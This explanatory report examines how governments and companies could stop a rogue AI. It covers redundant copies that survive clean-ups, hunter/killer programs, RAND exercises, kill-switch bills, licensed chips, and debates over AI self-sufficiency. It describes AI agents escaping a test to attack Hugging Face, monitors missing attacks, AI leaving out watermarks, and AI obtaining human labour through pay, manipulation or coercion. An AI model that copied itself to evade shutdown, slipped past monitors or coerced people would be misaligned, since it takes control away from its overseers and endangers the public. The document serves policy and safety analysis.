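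Suppose that it divides a 500 GB file into 500 pieces and stores each piece on 20 devices, 10,000 in all. If a clean-up erases a fraction f of the devices at random, the chance that the complete file survives is

(1 − f²⁰)⁵⁰⁰.

If half the devices are erased, the file still has a 99.95% chance of surviving. That chance falls to 20% if three-quarters are erased, and to practically zero if nine-tenths are. The clean-up can miss some devices, but it has to reach a far larger share of them than the one after the GameOver Zeus takedown, when most of the infections remained after a month.

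A stored copy of the AI does nothing until it is loaded into enough memory to run. Gruetzemacher accepts that running the AI across home devices would be very slow, so data centres are the most important places to check. He suggests restarting them in a special safe mode and running diagnostic tests before normal work resumes. The surest method he describes is to keep some restrictions permanently or to replace the affected networks and computers. He doubts that any government would agree to this unless the incident had already come close to destroying civilisation.

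Gruetzemacher would also use Vermeer's hunter/killer AI at this stage. He argues that such tools cannot cut an AI off from its computers and power quickly enough to contain it. Vermeer places them first, before any restriction of the internet.

Whether to shut down the network or release the hunting program first depends on where the AI's copies are. The program needs a network to travel, so after a shutdown someone would have to install it on each isolated machine. Staff could do that in a data centre, but millions of home computers would depend on their owners, most of whom probably wouldn't do it for weeks. Releasing the program before the shutdown would let it reach those computers by itself, but would also warn the rogue AI and give it time to move.

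### Tracing the machines

Every targeted measure requires someone to find the hardware first. Barnett and colleagues suggest starting with the network addresses the AI communicates from. An address leads to a machine, or at least to the company that provides its connection, but the machine may only be a relay, as in the Hugging Face attack.

Watermarks, hidden patterns that some AI systems put into the text they write, could help people recognise the AI's messages, but an AI that controls its own software could probably leave them out.

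Barnett and colleagues also propose making it harder for the AI to get new machines and money. Cloud providers, online financial services and freelance work websites could require customers to prove they are real people. Governments could look for weaknesses in important systems before the AI does, and run campaigns to persuade people not to help it. These measures are much cheaper than turning off infrastructure and would also hinder ordinary criminals. But they wouldn't affect a copy that already had all the hardware it needed.

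Once the authorities have found the AI, shutting it down is technically fairly simple if it is confined to data centres. If it has spread widely over personal computers, Barnett and colleagues do not know whether a shutdown is possible. They list electromagnetic weapons, cyberweapons that would reach computers everywhere, and turning off parts of the power grid as subjects for further research. Vermeer's paper, published a few months later, makes the electromagnetic option look considerably less promising.

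Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI already runs on phones and laptops as well as in data centres, and that people would have to find all of it before they could shut it down. That is true of AI in general, but the authorities would be looking for one particular system. If it were a frontier model, most phones and laptops could not run it.

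### Working out who is responsible

Officials may not know at first that they are dealing with a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND held over two months from spring 2025 to find out how people would handle this. The 50 participants were 17 current or former US government officials and 33 analysts. In each two-hour session, they played the president's senior national security advisers.

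The exercise began with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and utilities that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was behind them. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had carried out the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to deter further Chinese action, for example against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to close off networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.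 If they wrongly blamed China in the first week, they could therefore lose its help when they needed it the following week.

Participants found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of essential services and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. Those in every session also thought it would help to set up a private channel to China in advance for this kind of emergency.

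The participants in the exercises knew little about what they could switch off. They asked for lists of the systems most at risk and for ways to stop particular machines instead of all of them. They were also unsure whether a coordinated shutdown was possible, and some pointed out that the AI might have compromised the phones and networks they would use to organise it. In sessions on the public's role, some participants wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that people would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

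These sessions are better evidence of officials' likely confusion than of which response would work. Nobody tested a response against a working AI, and the organisers told participants who the culprit was in the second half. In July 2026, OpenAI's own records helped establish whose model had attacked Hugging Face, but if an AI were running on stolen machines, there might be no company with such records.

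### The harm done by the response

The participants also asked what side effects their emergency measures would have, and nobody could tell them. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital infrastructure for several days could break supply chains, since deliveries of food and medicine depend on it. Turning off the power would be worse because water supplies and medical equipment would fail too, and he thinks billions of people could be affected. The harm would grow for as long as the search for hidden copies continued.

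Gruetzemacher proposes a threshold for acting. A government should turn to a more severe class of response once the damage from the incident is about as great as the damage the response would cause. This seems too late for an AI that is still spreading, because waiting for the damage to build up gives it time to become harder to stop. It would make more sense to compare the cost of the response with the harm it could still prevent. In simple form, a shutdown is worthwhile if

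p × s × L > C,

where p is the chance that the AI will cause a catastrophe if nobody acts, s is the chance that the shutdown would prevent it, L is the loss from the catastrophe and C is the cost of the shutdown. With p = 0.5 and s = 0.2, the catastrophe would have to be more than ten times as costly as the shutdown. Vermeer's doubts about whether his options would work amount to a low value of s, and a low value makes the most destructive responses hard to justify except against a threat to humanity's survival.

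Better preparation would lower C. Gruetzemacher wants governments to secure supplies of food and medicine and to make the power system more robust. He considers food the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global disaster. With these preparations in place, leaders might be more willing to order a shutdown in time. He adds that an AI might be less likely to attempt a takeover if it expected people to respond. This deterrent effect is much more speculative than the effect on leaders, because it assumes that the AI plans ahead and believes the threat. The supplies would also be useful in other disasters.

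Society's growing reliance on AI also raises C, because turning off AI services becomes harmful in itself. Gary Barlet of Illumio told ITPro that losing access to a model could disrupt businesses' work overnight. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, expects smaller firms to suffer more, since many depend on the same few models and can't afford alternatives. Both companies sell security products, but the outages of 2025 and 2026 support their general point.

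Stopping an agent halfway through a job can cause trouble too. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system. The payment may still go through after the agent stops, so someone has to check what the agent left unfinished.

Gruetzemacher argues that a society can lose control of AI by depending on it too much. Over the years, people may forget how to do the work themselves or become unable to agree to switch the systems off. His circuit breakers are poorly suited to this problem because they respond to sudden events, and a gradual loss of skills never triggers one. Regular practice at running essential services without AI would address the problem more directly and show which services could not run without it.

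The defenders may need AI as well. In all four RAND exercises, some participants argued that the United States would have to keep developing AI during the crisis to defend its networks. Closing data centres across a country would deprive both the rogue AI and the defenders of computers. A backup model on the defenders' own hardware, like the one Hugging Face used in July, would help in a national shutdown only if that hardware still had power.

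## Off switches in law and in chips

Plans for stopping a rogue AI assume that someone has the technical means and legal power to turn off the machines it runs on. Several lawmakers want AI companies to prepare a way to do this in advance, and some researchers want to build an off switch into the chips. The proposals differ in who would control the switch and which copies of a model it could shut down.

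### What California meant by a full shutdown

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), usually called SB 1047, would have applied to AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as stopping all training of the model and shutting down the model and all its derivatives under the developer's control, including exact copies and copies combined with other software.

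This is not a full shutdown in the strict sense, because the developer could have kept the weights and restarted the model at will. The duty also did not cover copies that other people controlled. If someone stole the weights and the theft raised the risk of serious harm, the developer had to tell the state's attorney general, but nobody had to be able to shut down the stolen copy.

The bill also required developers to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. It did not require them to keep a backup ready, so a water company that relied on the model could still have lost it without warning.

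According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down any machines that a customer was using to train an advanced model. The final bill counted machines as a cluster only if they were connected by data-centre links of over 100 Gbit/s, which excludes machines that train a model together over the ordinary internet.

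Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting in his veto message that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Another California Assembly analysis describes a later, much less demanding bill. The bill would require developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in a critical incident, but would not require them to have that ability.

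### A stop button for one system at a time

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants or that help to run power grids. The people who oversee such a system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The supplier must build this in, and the organisation that uses the system must assign someone to oversee it. An employer could therefore stop its own recruitment software, but the model behind it would keep running for everyone else.

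The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

Some companies already sell switches on a similar scale. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, offers one that can halt a single request, an agent or a customer's whole account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The switch blocks the passwords and keys an agent needs. MuleSoft says the block works even if the agent tries to evade it, but an agent that had obtained other keys could presumably still use those.

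### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would cover companies that offer an AI system to others, if they earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year and the computing used to develop it would cost over $100 million. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing answers, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down.

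The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these abilities after a serious incident:

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then orders a response in proportion to the incident, up to a shutdown.
2. The company carries out the order, preserves the model weights and the records of the system's activity, notifies users as far as it can, and confirms that it has complied.
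3. Homeland Security checks this, for example with an audit or an on-site inspection.
4. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary does not decide within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court.

Preserving the weights lets investigators study what went wrong, but it also means that the model could run again.

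The bill's list of serious incidents includes unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It also includes incidents that need not harm anyone, such as interference with an order to shut a system down, or a system gaining access to its own weights without permission. The Secretary could therefore act before a catastrophe, but only after a listed incident had occurred.

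The bill does not count incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered it. Whether the testing exclusion would apply is arguable, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's agents had left theirs. The model's unreleased status is a stronger reason to think the attack would not be covered, since the bill is aimed at systems that companies offer to others.

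A company could also refuse to obey. The German broadcaster DW notes that the switch would still depend on private companies cooperating. Homeland Security could fine a company up to $20 million for each day it defied an emergency order. That is almost 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company the bill would cover, but about 15% of the daily revenue of a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

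### Objections, and the bill's progress

The draft of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Critics nevertheless quickly called the bill a knee-jerk reaction to the attack, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave Reason stronger objections. He doubts that the government could use such a power in time to stop a cyberattack, and he expects companies to meet the legal minimum instead of competing on safety.

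The bill's deadlines support his point about speed. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, while OpenAI needed less than nine days to notice its agents' attack and begin to stop them. Moran has introduced a separate bill that would shorten the deadline to seven days, according to an article that Ted Lieu's office posted in August, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026).

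Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks policymakers should require monitoring instead of an off switch. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, quotes him as saying that AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being shut down. The July attack partly supports him. OpenAI's agents took over other people's machines, but the company could stop them once it knew what they were doing.

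Monitoring is not a dependable substitute either. Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Axios reports that the monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. The attacks were designed for the test, so the results don't show how often the monitoring would miss ordinary misbehaviour.

Congress had passed none of these measures by early December 2026. On 16 September the Republican senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a switch but let the companies decide when to use it. His colleague Rand Paul blocked the attempt and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions (Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). Lieu's bill was still in committee on 26 November.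 Lieu wants it passed before January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership and his party takes control of both chambers.

The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final AI law should contain. Giella reports that President Trump had also threatened to veto Democratic legislation, though AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties sometimes agree.

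The government can already interrupt some AI services without a new law, as its export controls on Anthropic's models showed in June 2026. Lieu's bill would at least specify the grounds for a shutdown order and a way to appeal.

### Chips that need a licence

A chip that stops working without permission would not depend on the AI company's cooperation. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that need a valid operating licence to run. Such a system could use digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce:

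1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity number and a protected circuit that checks signatures.
2. A licensing authority uses its secret key to sign a licence for that chip, valid for a set time or a set amount of computing.
3. The owner loads the licence. The chip checks the signature and a built-in counter, so that nobody can use an old licence again.
4. The chip works until the licence runs out. Without a new one, it stops or slows down.

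The authority can stop a chip by withholding its next licence, without having to find the chip or send it a command. This would be a great advantage against an AI running on stolen or hidden hardware.

The difficult choice is how long a licence should last. Suppose owners renew only when a licence expires, and expiry dates are spread evenly. The table shows how fast the authority could stop chips, and how many would stop by mistake if the licensing system failed for 14 hours, about as long as the AWS outage of October 2025.

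| Length of licence | Average time a chip keeps working after the authority decides not to renew | Chips that a 14-hour licensing failure would stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 58% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 8% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 2% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 0.6% |

A long licence is of little use against an AI that can copy itself in an hour, but a short one makes every data centre depend on the licensing system. Owners could renew early to protect themselves against short failures of that system, but their chips would then also keep working longer after a decision to stop them. When server leases expired in the AWS outage, virtual machines that were already running stayed up. A lapse in chip licences would be more severe because it would stop those machines too.

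A thief with the authority's secret key could license any chip, perhaps without the authority noticing. The thief could turn off other people's chips only if the design also let the authority cancel licences early. If the manufacturer had built the signature check permanently into the hardware, replacing the stolen key would require new chips, which could be expensive. If software could change the check, attackers could target the update system instead.

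The authority could reduce this risk by giving keys to five holders and requiring signatures from any three. If each key had an independent 1% chance of being stolen, a thief would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting three. Renewals would also continue if two holders were attacked or refused to sign.

Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist, but CNAS says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to coordinate to ensure that all the best chips included the mechanism.

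American lawmakers are currently paying more attention to where chips are than to whether they can run. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a push to add several chip bills to the annual defence bill, including the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. Nvidia has also said it will make some overseas cloud providers verify where its chips are. Such checks would help an authority find a chip but would not stop it from running.

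Even if a licensing rule began tomorrow, existing chips would keep working without a licence. If total computing capacity doubled every seven months, as the record capacity of a single site has, these chips would make up only about 9% of the total after two years. But those that had not worn out could still do as much work as before.

### The switch as a target

Any central off switch adds a single point of failure. An attacker who forged a shutdown order, or blocked licence renewals, could disable services that hospitals and banks rely on. The danger would be greatest with off switches built into chips, because one licensing authority could affect every company at once.

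One reply is that leaving the government without a shutdown power would be worse. Lieu argues that AI systems can already go rogue and resist people's attempts to intervene, so the government needs clear authority and a process for shutting them down. His bill tries to limit the damage from a mistaken order. In writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities or moving work to a backup or an earlier version.

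A company's own off switch probably adds little danger, since a company that runs a model on its own machines can already stop it. A government channel for shutdown orders and a licensing authority would both be new, and both would need the kind of protection banks give large payments, with several people confirming each decision.

### Halts prepared in advance

The MIRI researchers Barnett, Scher and Abecassis want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI work before anything escapes. They argue that governments would need to know where AI chips are, control the production of new ones, check what existing chips are doing, and prevent model weights and dangerous research from spreading. These abilities would take a long time to build, so governments would have to start before they knew whether they would need a halt.

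Barnett and colleagues want to concentrate AI chips in a small number of registered, monitored data centres, because governments cannot enforce a halt on chips they do not know about. If the world had ten million AI chips and governments had registered 99% of them, the 100,000 unregistered chips would be about six times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3 405B.

Some people in the industry want similar preparations. In early August 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to the article that Ted Lieu's office posted.

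### The case for dispersal

Putting computers in a few permitted places makes each fire or drone strike more damaging. Losing one of five equal sites removes 20% of capacity, compared with 2% if there are fifty. Concentration also favors the companies that own the permitted sites, because a new competitor would have to rent space from them or win approval for its own site.

People who favour dispersal also worry about who would have the power to cut off other people's access. Thierer thinks the power in Lieu's bill is more likely to be misused, or to cause unforeseen problems, than to stop an emergency. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, customers in other countries lost access because of an order from a government they could not vote out. Lieu's bill would give such customers notice of a shutdown where practicable, but only the company could use its appeal procedure.

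Resilience and control conflict less than they might seem to. To control a service, an authority needs to know where its sites are, but there can be many of them. Having several sites far apart can protect the service against accidents, and none of them has to be secret. For example, a service with twenty registered data centres in ten countries could withstand the loss of any one and still be open to inspection. Competition could survive too, if new companies could register sites on the same terms as established ones.

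No such arrangement would satisfy people who want nobody to have the power to cut others off, because a halt requires that power. Dividing the licensing keys among several countries would stop any one of them from acting alone, but a majority could still act against the rest. Dividing the keys would also slow a decision to stop a dangerous AI if the key holders disagreed.

### Weights that nobody can recall

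A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up its ability to shut the model down. It can close its service and remove the download page, but it can't delete files that other people have saved. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model and each independently has a 99.9% chance of deleting it when asked. The chance that all of them will delete it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

| Rule or proposal | Who could stop the model | Copies out of reach |
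|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Its developer | Any that the developer does not control |
| Article 14 (not yet in force for high-risk systems) | The person overseeing one high-risk system | The same model in any other use |
| AI Kill Switch Act (pending) | The company, by choice or by government order | Downloaded copies, and possibly models in internal tests |
| Licensed chips (proposed) | Whoever issues the licences | Copies on older or unlicensed chips |

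Licensed chips are the only one of these switches that could stop a published model on a stranger's machine, because the chip needs permission to run, whoever owns the weights. They would not stop a copy on an ordinary laptop unless governments extended licensing to consumer hardware, which would give the licensing authority power over people's own computers as well as data centres.

Published weights are permanent, which is also their main attraction for people who want a dependable service. No company or government could have withdrawn the open model that Hugging Face used to analyse the July attack.

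A company can publish a model's weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are out, which is a reason to wait when the model's risks are unclear. The best open models are still behind the best closed ones. In late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, with 58 points. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of other open models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). This gap gives researchers some time to find dangerous abilities in closed models, while developers can still withdraw those models, before open models have the same abilities.

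## Whether AI could keep its own hardware running without people

An AI model has to run on machines that people maintain, even if it is a stolen or hidden copy or nobody can take back its weights. This dependence exists without any law or special chip design. How long it lasts depends on how much human work the machines need and how soon robots could do that work. Whether people could use the dependence to stop an AI is a separate question.

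### What software can fix and what needs hands

Software already handles most failures in large training runs. Meta's 2024 run for Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips but needed significant manual intervention only three times, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*.

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a more recent Meta job that used about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of them. The Llama 3 run had about 3.8, assuming eight chips per server, so reliability has improved. But clusters have also grown, and Salpekar and colleagues estimate that one with 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. If the whole job stopped for ten minutes each time, it would spend only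 44% of its time training. They raise this to 80% by splitting the machines into groups that each hold a copy of the model and restarting only the group with the fault.

When software handles a hardware failure, it usually removes the faulty server from the job and brings in a spare. A person still has to repair the server unless a restart fixes it. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 servers, three of them spares, with 504 GPUs in total. The cluster had 17 failures in 55 days. Ten were of types that normally need only a restart or a reset, yet only four of 12 series of automatic restarts got the training going again. Manual recovery succeeded even less often, in 12.5% of cases, though the staff may have faced harder faults.

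Some faults took people a long time to understand. At Meta, wrong calculations caused 37 interruptions. Staff traced them to seven servers, in investigations that took hours to days. In Lablup's cluster, a storage bottleneck appeared only when about 60 servers ran together, and five organisations had to pool their data to explain it.

According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has reported that 2% to 5% of the hardware in its AI clusters fails each month and that many failures need a repair by the supplier. If nobody repaired anything and these rates stayed constant, half the hardware would be out of use after 14 to 34 months. Faults that a restart can clear would slow the decline, and ageing parts would speed it up.

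### Fuel, chips and mines

A site without electricity stops much sooner. Nearly all data centres in Virginia, the world's largest market for them, keep diesel generators for power cuts, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by JLARC, the state legislature's audit body. The Uptime Institute's standard requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, according to the trade magazine Mission Critical. Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom* gives an upper figure of 96 hours.

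These reserves suit short interruptions. Most Virginia operators told JLARC they had no more than two minor outages per site in two years, nearly all lasting a few hours. In a long blackout, drivers would have to keep bringing fuel. Experts quoted in Bisnow's *Why Using Diesel Generators At Virginia Data Centers Poses 'A Real Risk'* say a generator in constant use typically needs a refill every 48 hours. By the end of 2025, Virginia had issued permits for more than 10,500 data-centre generators. If they all ran at once, they would need over 5,000 refills a day, many of them in the same crowded area.

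A data centre needs few people once it is running. A typical one in Virginia has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. Building it takes 12 to 18 months and up to 1,500 people. Many more people further up the supply chain mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build the machines that do the etching. Others build and run the power stations. Virginia could need one large new gas plant every two years for 15 years to meet just half of the electricity demand that JLARC forecasts for the state.

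If this supply chain stopped, existing chips would keep working for years. But nobody could replace those that wore out, and the number of AI copies could grow only as far as better software allowed.

### Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra of METR defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots they need, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died (*Self-sufficient AI*, Planned Obsolescence newsletter, 2026).

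She chose this milestone partly because self-sufficiency is more concrete than "artificial general intelligence", and people keep arguing over whether that has already arrived. It is also relevant to the fear that AI could kill everyone. AIs that did so before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves, because nobody would be left to maintain their hardware.

The definition requires the robots and factories to exist already. An AI that knew how to run a power station but had no robots there would not qualify. Cotra expects the robots and factories to follow soon after AI can handle production, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their own. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

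Cotra thinks that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years of January 2026, and that one more likely than not will exist within ten. She concedes that many people would find this absurd.

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she says this is still far off. Machines have made farming far more productive, but they would produce nothing without people, and she says the same of every other major sector. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can first produce something in a sector on their own, however slowly, and she thinks AI research is close to it. She says AI would then speed up its own development until it could learn physical skills from little data. After that, automating the production of AI would mainly require making enough robots and putting AI in enough places.

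### Lee's case for a much later date

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, disputes that last step. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, his 2026 debate with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*, he gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts a 10% or 20% chance on its never happening. He would not be surprised if AI had the necessary intelligence within ten years, so he and Cotra disagree mostly about its physical abilities.

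His pessimism comes from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots bring lunch to students at a university and thought they would soon be everywhere. The robots worked, and the company has grown a great deal, but such robots are still uncommon. He suspects that repairs, human upkeep and thin profits slowed their spread. This is evidence against Cotra's view that adoption would take only a couple of years, although automating a chip factory would be far more valuable than automating lunch delivery.

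Lee argues that robots dance well but struggle to pick something up with their hands without crushing it, whereas the human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Cotra thinks the weak point is more likely to be the robots' software, as she believes it was with self-driving cars. Better software has sometimes made up for simple hardware. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) mention a company whose robots do high-precision tasks with basic grippers. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the equipment around them, for example with bigger knobs.

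A prototype robot may run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) estimates that a one-megawatt data centre in space, where technicians can't easily visit, would need about 70 repairs a year. At a gigawatt, that would be about 190 a day. Robots would do the standard work by swapping parts designed for robots to handle, so they would not need human-like hands. But engineers would still have to develop robots that can rescue other robots, and a gigawatt system would also need warehouses, repair facilities and technical staff.

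Lee expects that getting from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cost-effective robots will take 10 to 20 years. Cotra replies that if production of good robots were doubling every year, it would be sensible to extend the trend, as with solar panels. Lee accepts this for manufacturing but not for repairability. He thinks repairability is as hard to predict as how long Waymo's self-driving software would take to go from handling 99% of situations to 99.99%.

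Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They don't trust the trend, because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Precision gears called reducers would currently limit production to about 500,000 a year. If a huge surge in demand began at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that people run the factories, and they don't account for robots helping to build more robots.

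The number of robots this output could keep at work depends on how long each one lasts. In the table, a return to the factory for repair counts as a replacement.

| Working life of a robot | Robots to build each year to keep 10 million working |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 520 million |
| 3 months | 40 million |
| 1 year | 10 million |
| 10 years | 1 million |

The output that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable would be more than enough if each machine lasted ten years, but none of the production rates they discuss would come close if each lasted only a week. Their estimates therefore make Cotra's ten-year timeline look possible, but only if somebody solves the durability problem Lee raises.

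Some skills depend on tacit knowledge, which exists only in workers' heads. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks left behind, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan each know the quirks of particular machines. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by reading and experimenting.

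Lee doubts that the profits would be so large, since the routine work in chip factories is probably automated already and the remaining staff handle the exceptions. Cotra answers that demand for AI chips is outgrowing the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, so anything that helps build more factories would be profitable.

Cotra also suggests a route that avoids humanoid robots, in which superintelligent AI might direct people and robots in a laboratory to create tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. Lee thinks smart enough AI would probably find a way, but that a new kind of technology could take decades to develop. Nobody can yet measure progress along this route, which makes Cotra's forecast harder to check.

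### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how good they are. Cotra wants to see a graph of improvements in robot hands and to know whether a great hand is impossible today or merely unprofitable. If general-purpose robot software stagnated over the next two or three years, she would expect the robot route to take longer. Lee would look especially at cost and ease of repair. He would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, as a sign that he was wrong.

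Cotra and Lee would interpret rapid progress in specialised robots differently. Cotra counts any machine that takes over a human task in chip or power production as a step towards self-sufficiency. Lee expects such machines to do 95% to 99% of a job and leave a person to carry the parts over or fix the machine when it breaks. If specialised robots spread while humanoids stayed rare, he would conclude that people were still essential.

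### How many people an AI population would need

The two also discuss a weaker milestone, in which some people remain but the AI directs their work. These workers might wear cameras and earpieces and need no special training. Lee expects this to be possible in theory a decade or more before robots can do everything.

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agrees. She thinks the number could fall to thousands if millions of robots did the rest of the work. Lee first says it would still take tens of millions of people, then says he doesn't know whether it would be millions or hundreds of millions, only that it would be more than thousands.

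Cotra's figure requires robots to do almost all of the work. If the work takes 20 million people today, robots doing 99% of it would still leave 200,000 people. To reduce that to 2,000, robots would have to do 99.99%, and Lee says this step from 99% to 99.99% was so hard to predict for Waymo.

Geography also limits how few people could keep the hardware running. Lee points out that if a Chilean mine needs a person for the 1% of tasks its robots can't do, that person has to be in Chile. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about 4.2 workers, each doing 40 hours a week. A supply chain with one person always on duty at each of 50,000 sites would therefore need about 210,000 people, however little work each of them did. A chain with 1,000 sites would need about 4,200.

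An AI could reduce the number by stockpiling parts, accepting a smaller population, or, if repairs could wait, sending crews from site to site. Cotra's figure is more plausible if the AI's goal is only to keep some data centres running for a few years than if its goal is to grow. She wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how many people it depends on, which would replace both guesses with a measurement.

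### Whether people could use this dependence to stop an AI

In Scientific American, Vermeer, who wrote the RAND paper on stopping a rogue AI, listed four things an AI would have to do to wipe out humanity. It would have to adopt that goal, gain control of dangerous physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and carry on without human support. His team judged that an AI that did not do all four would fail.

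Needing people would therefore give an AI a strong reason to keep them alive, but not necessarily leave them in charge. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for important physical work. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to Vermeer's team, argues that an AI would only have to break people's ability to resist, and could do without them later. Its example is a Dutch surrender after about 1,150 deaths in a population of nine million, or 0.01%. The comparison is imperfect because a conquering army has soldiers on the spot to enforce its orders, while an AI with few robots would need human enforcers and would have to secure their loyalty.

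An AI could obtain labour in several ways:

- **Pay.** This may need the least effort. A technician who replaces a faulty server usually has no reason to ask which model runs on it, and a driver who delivers diesel has even less. An AI with money could hire both through an ordinary company. Checks on customers' identities, of the kind Barnett and colleagues propose, would make this harder.
- **Persuasion.** Some people might help because they agreed with the AI or believed that they would benefit. Others might not know they were helping. Cotra suggests that an AI could manipulate people into building the infrastructure it needed to become self-sufficient, perhaps in secret.
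- **Coercion.** An AI that controlled weapons, or that could switch off essential services, could threaten people who refused to work. Lee hopes that people would not put up with taking orders through an earpiece.

Which of these would work depends on how many people the AI needs. Cotra worries most about the point when it needs only thousands or hundreds, because it could then manage with a few willing helpers or people it had coerced. But each of them would be harder to replace, so the authorities could seriously damage the AI's operations by finding and removing a small group.

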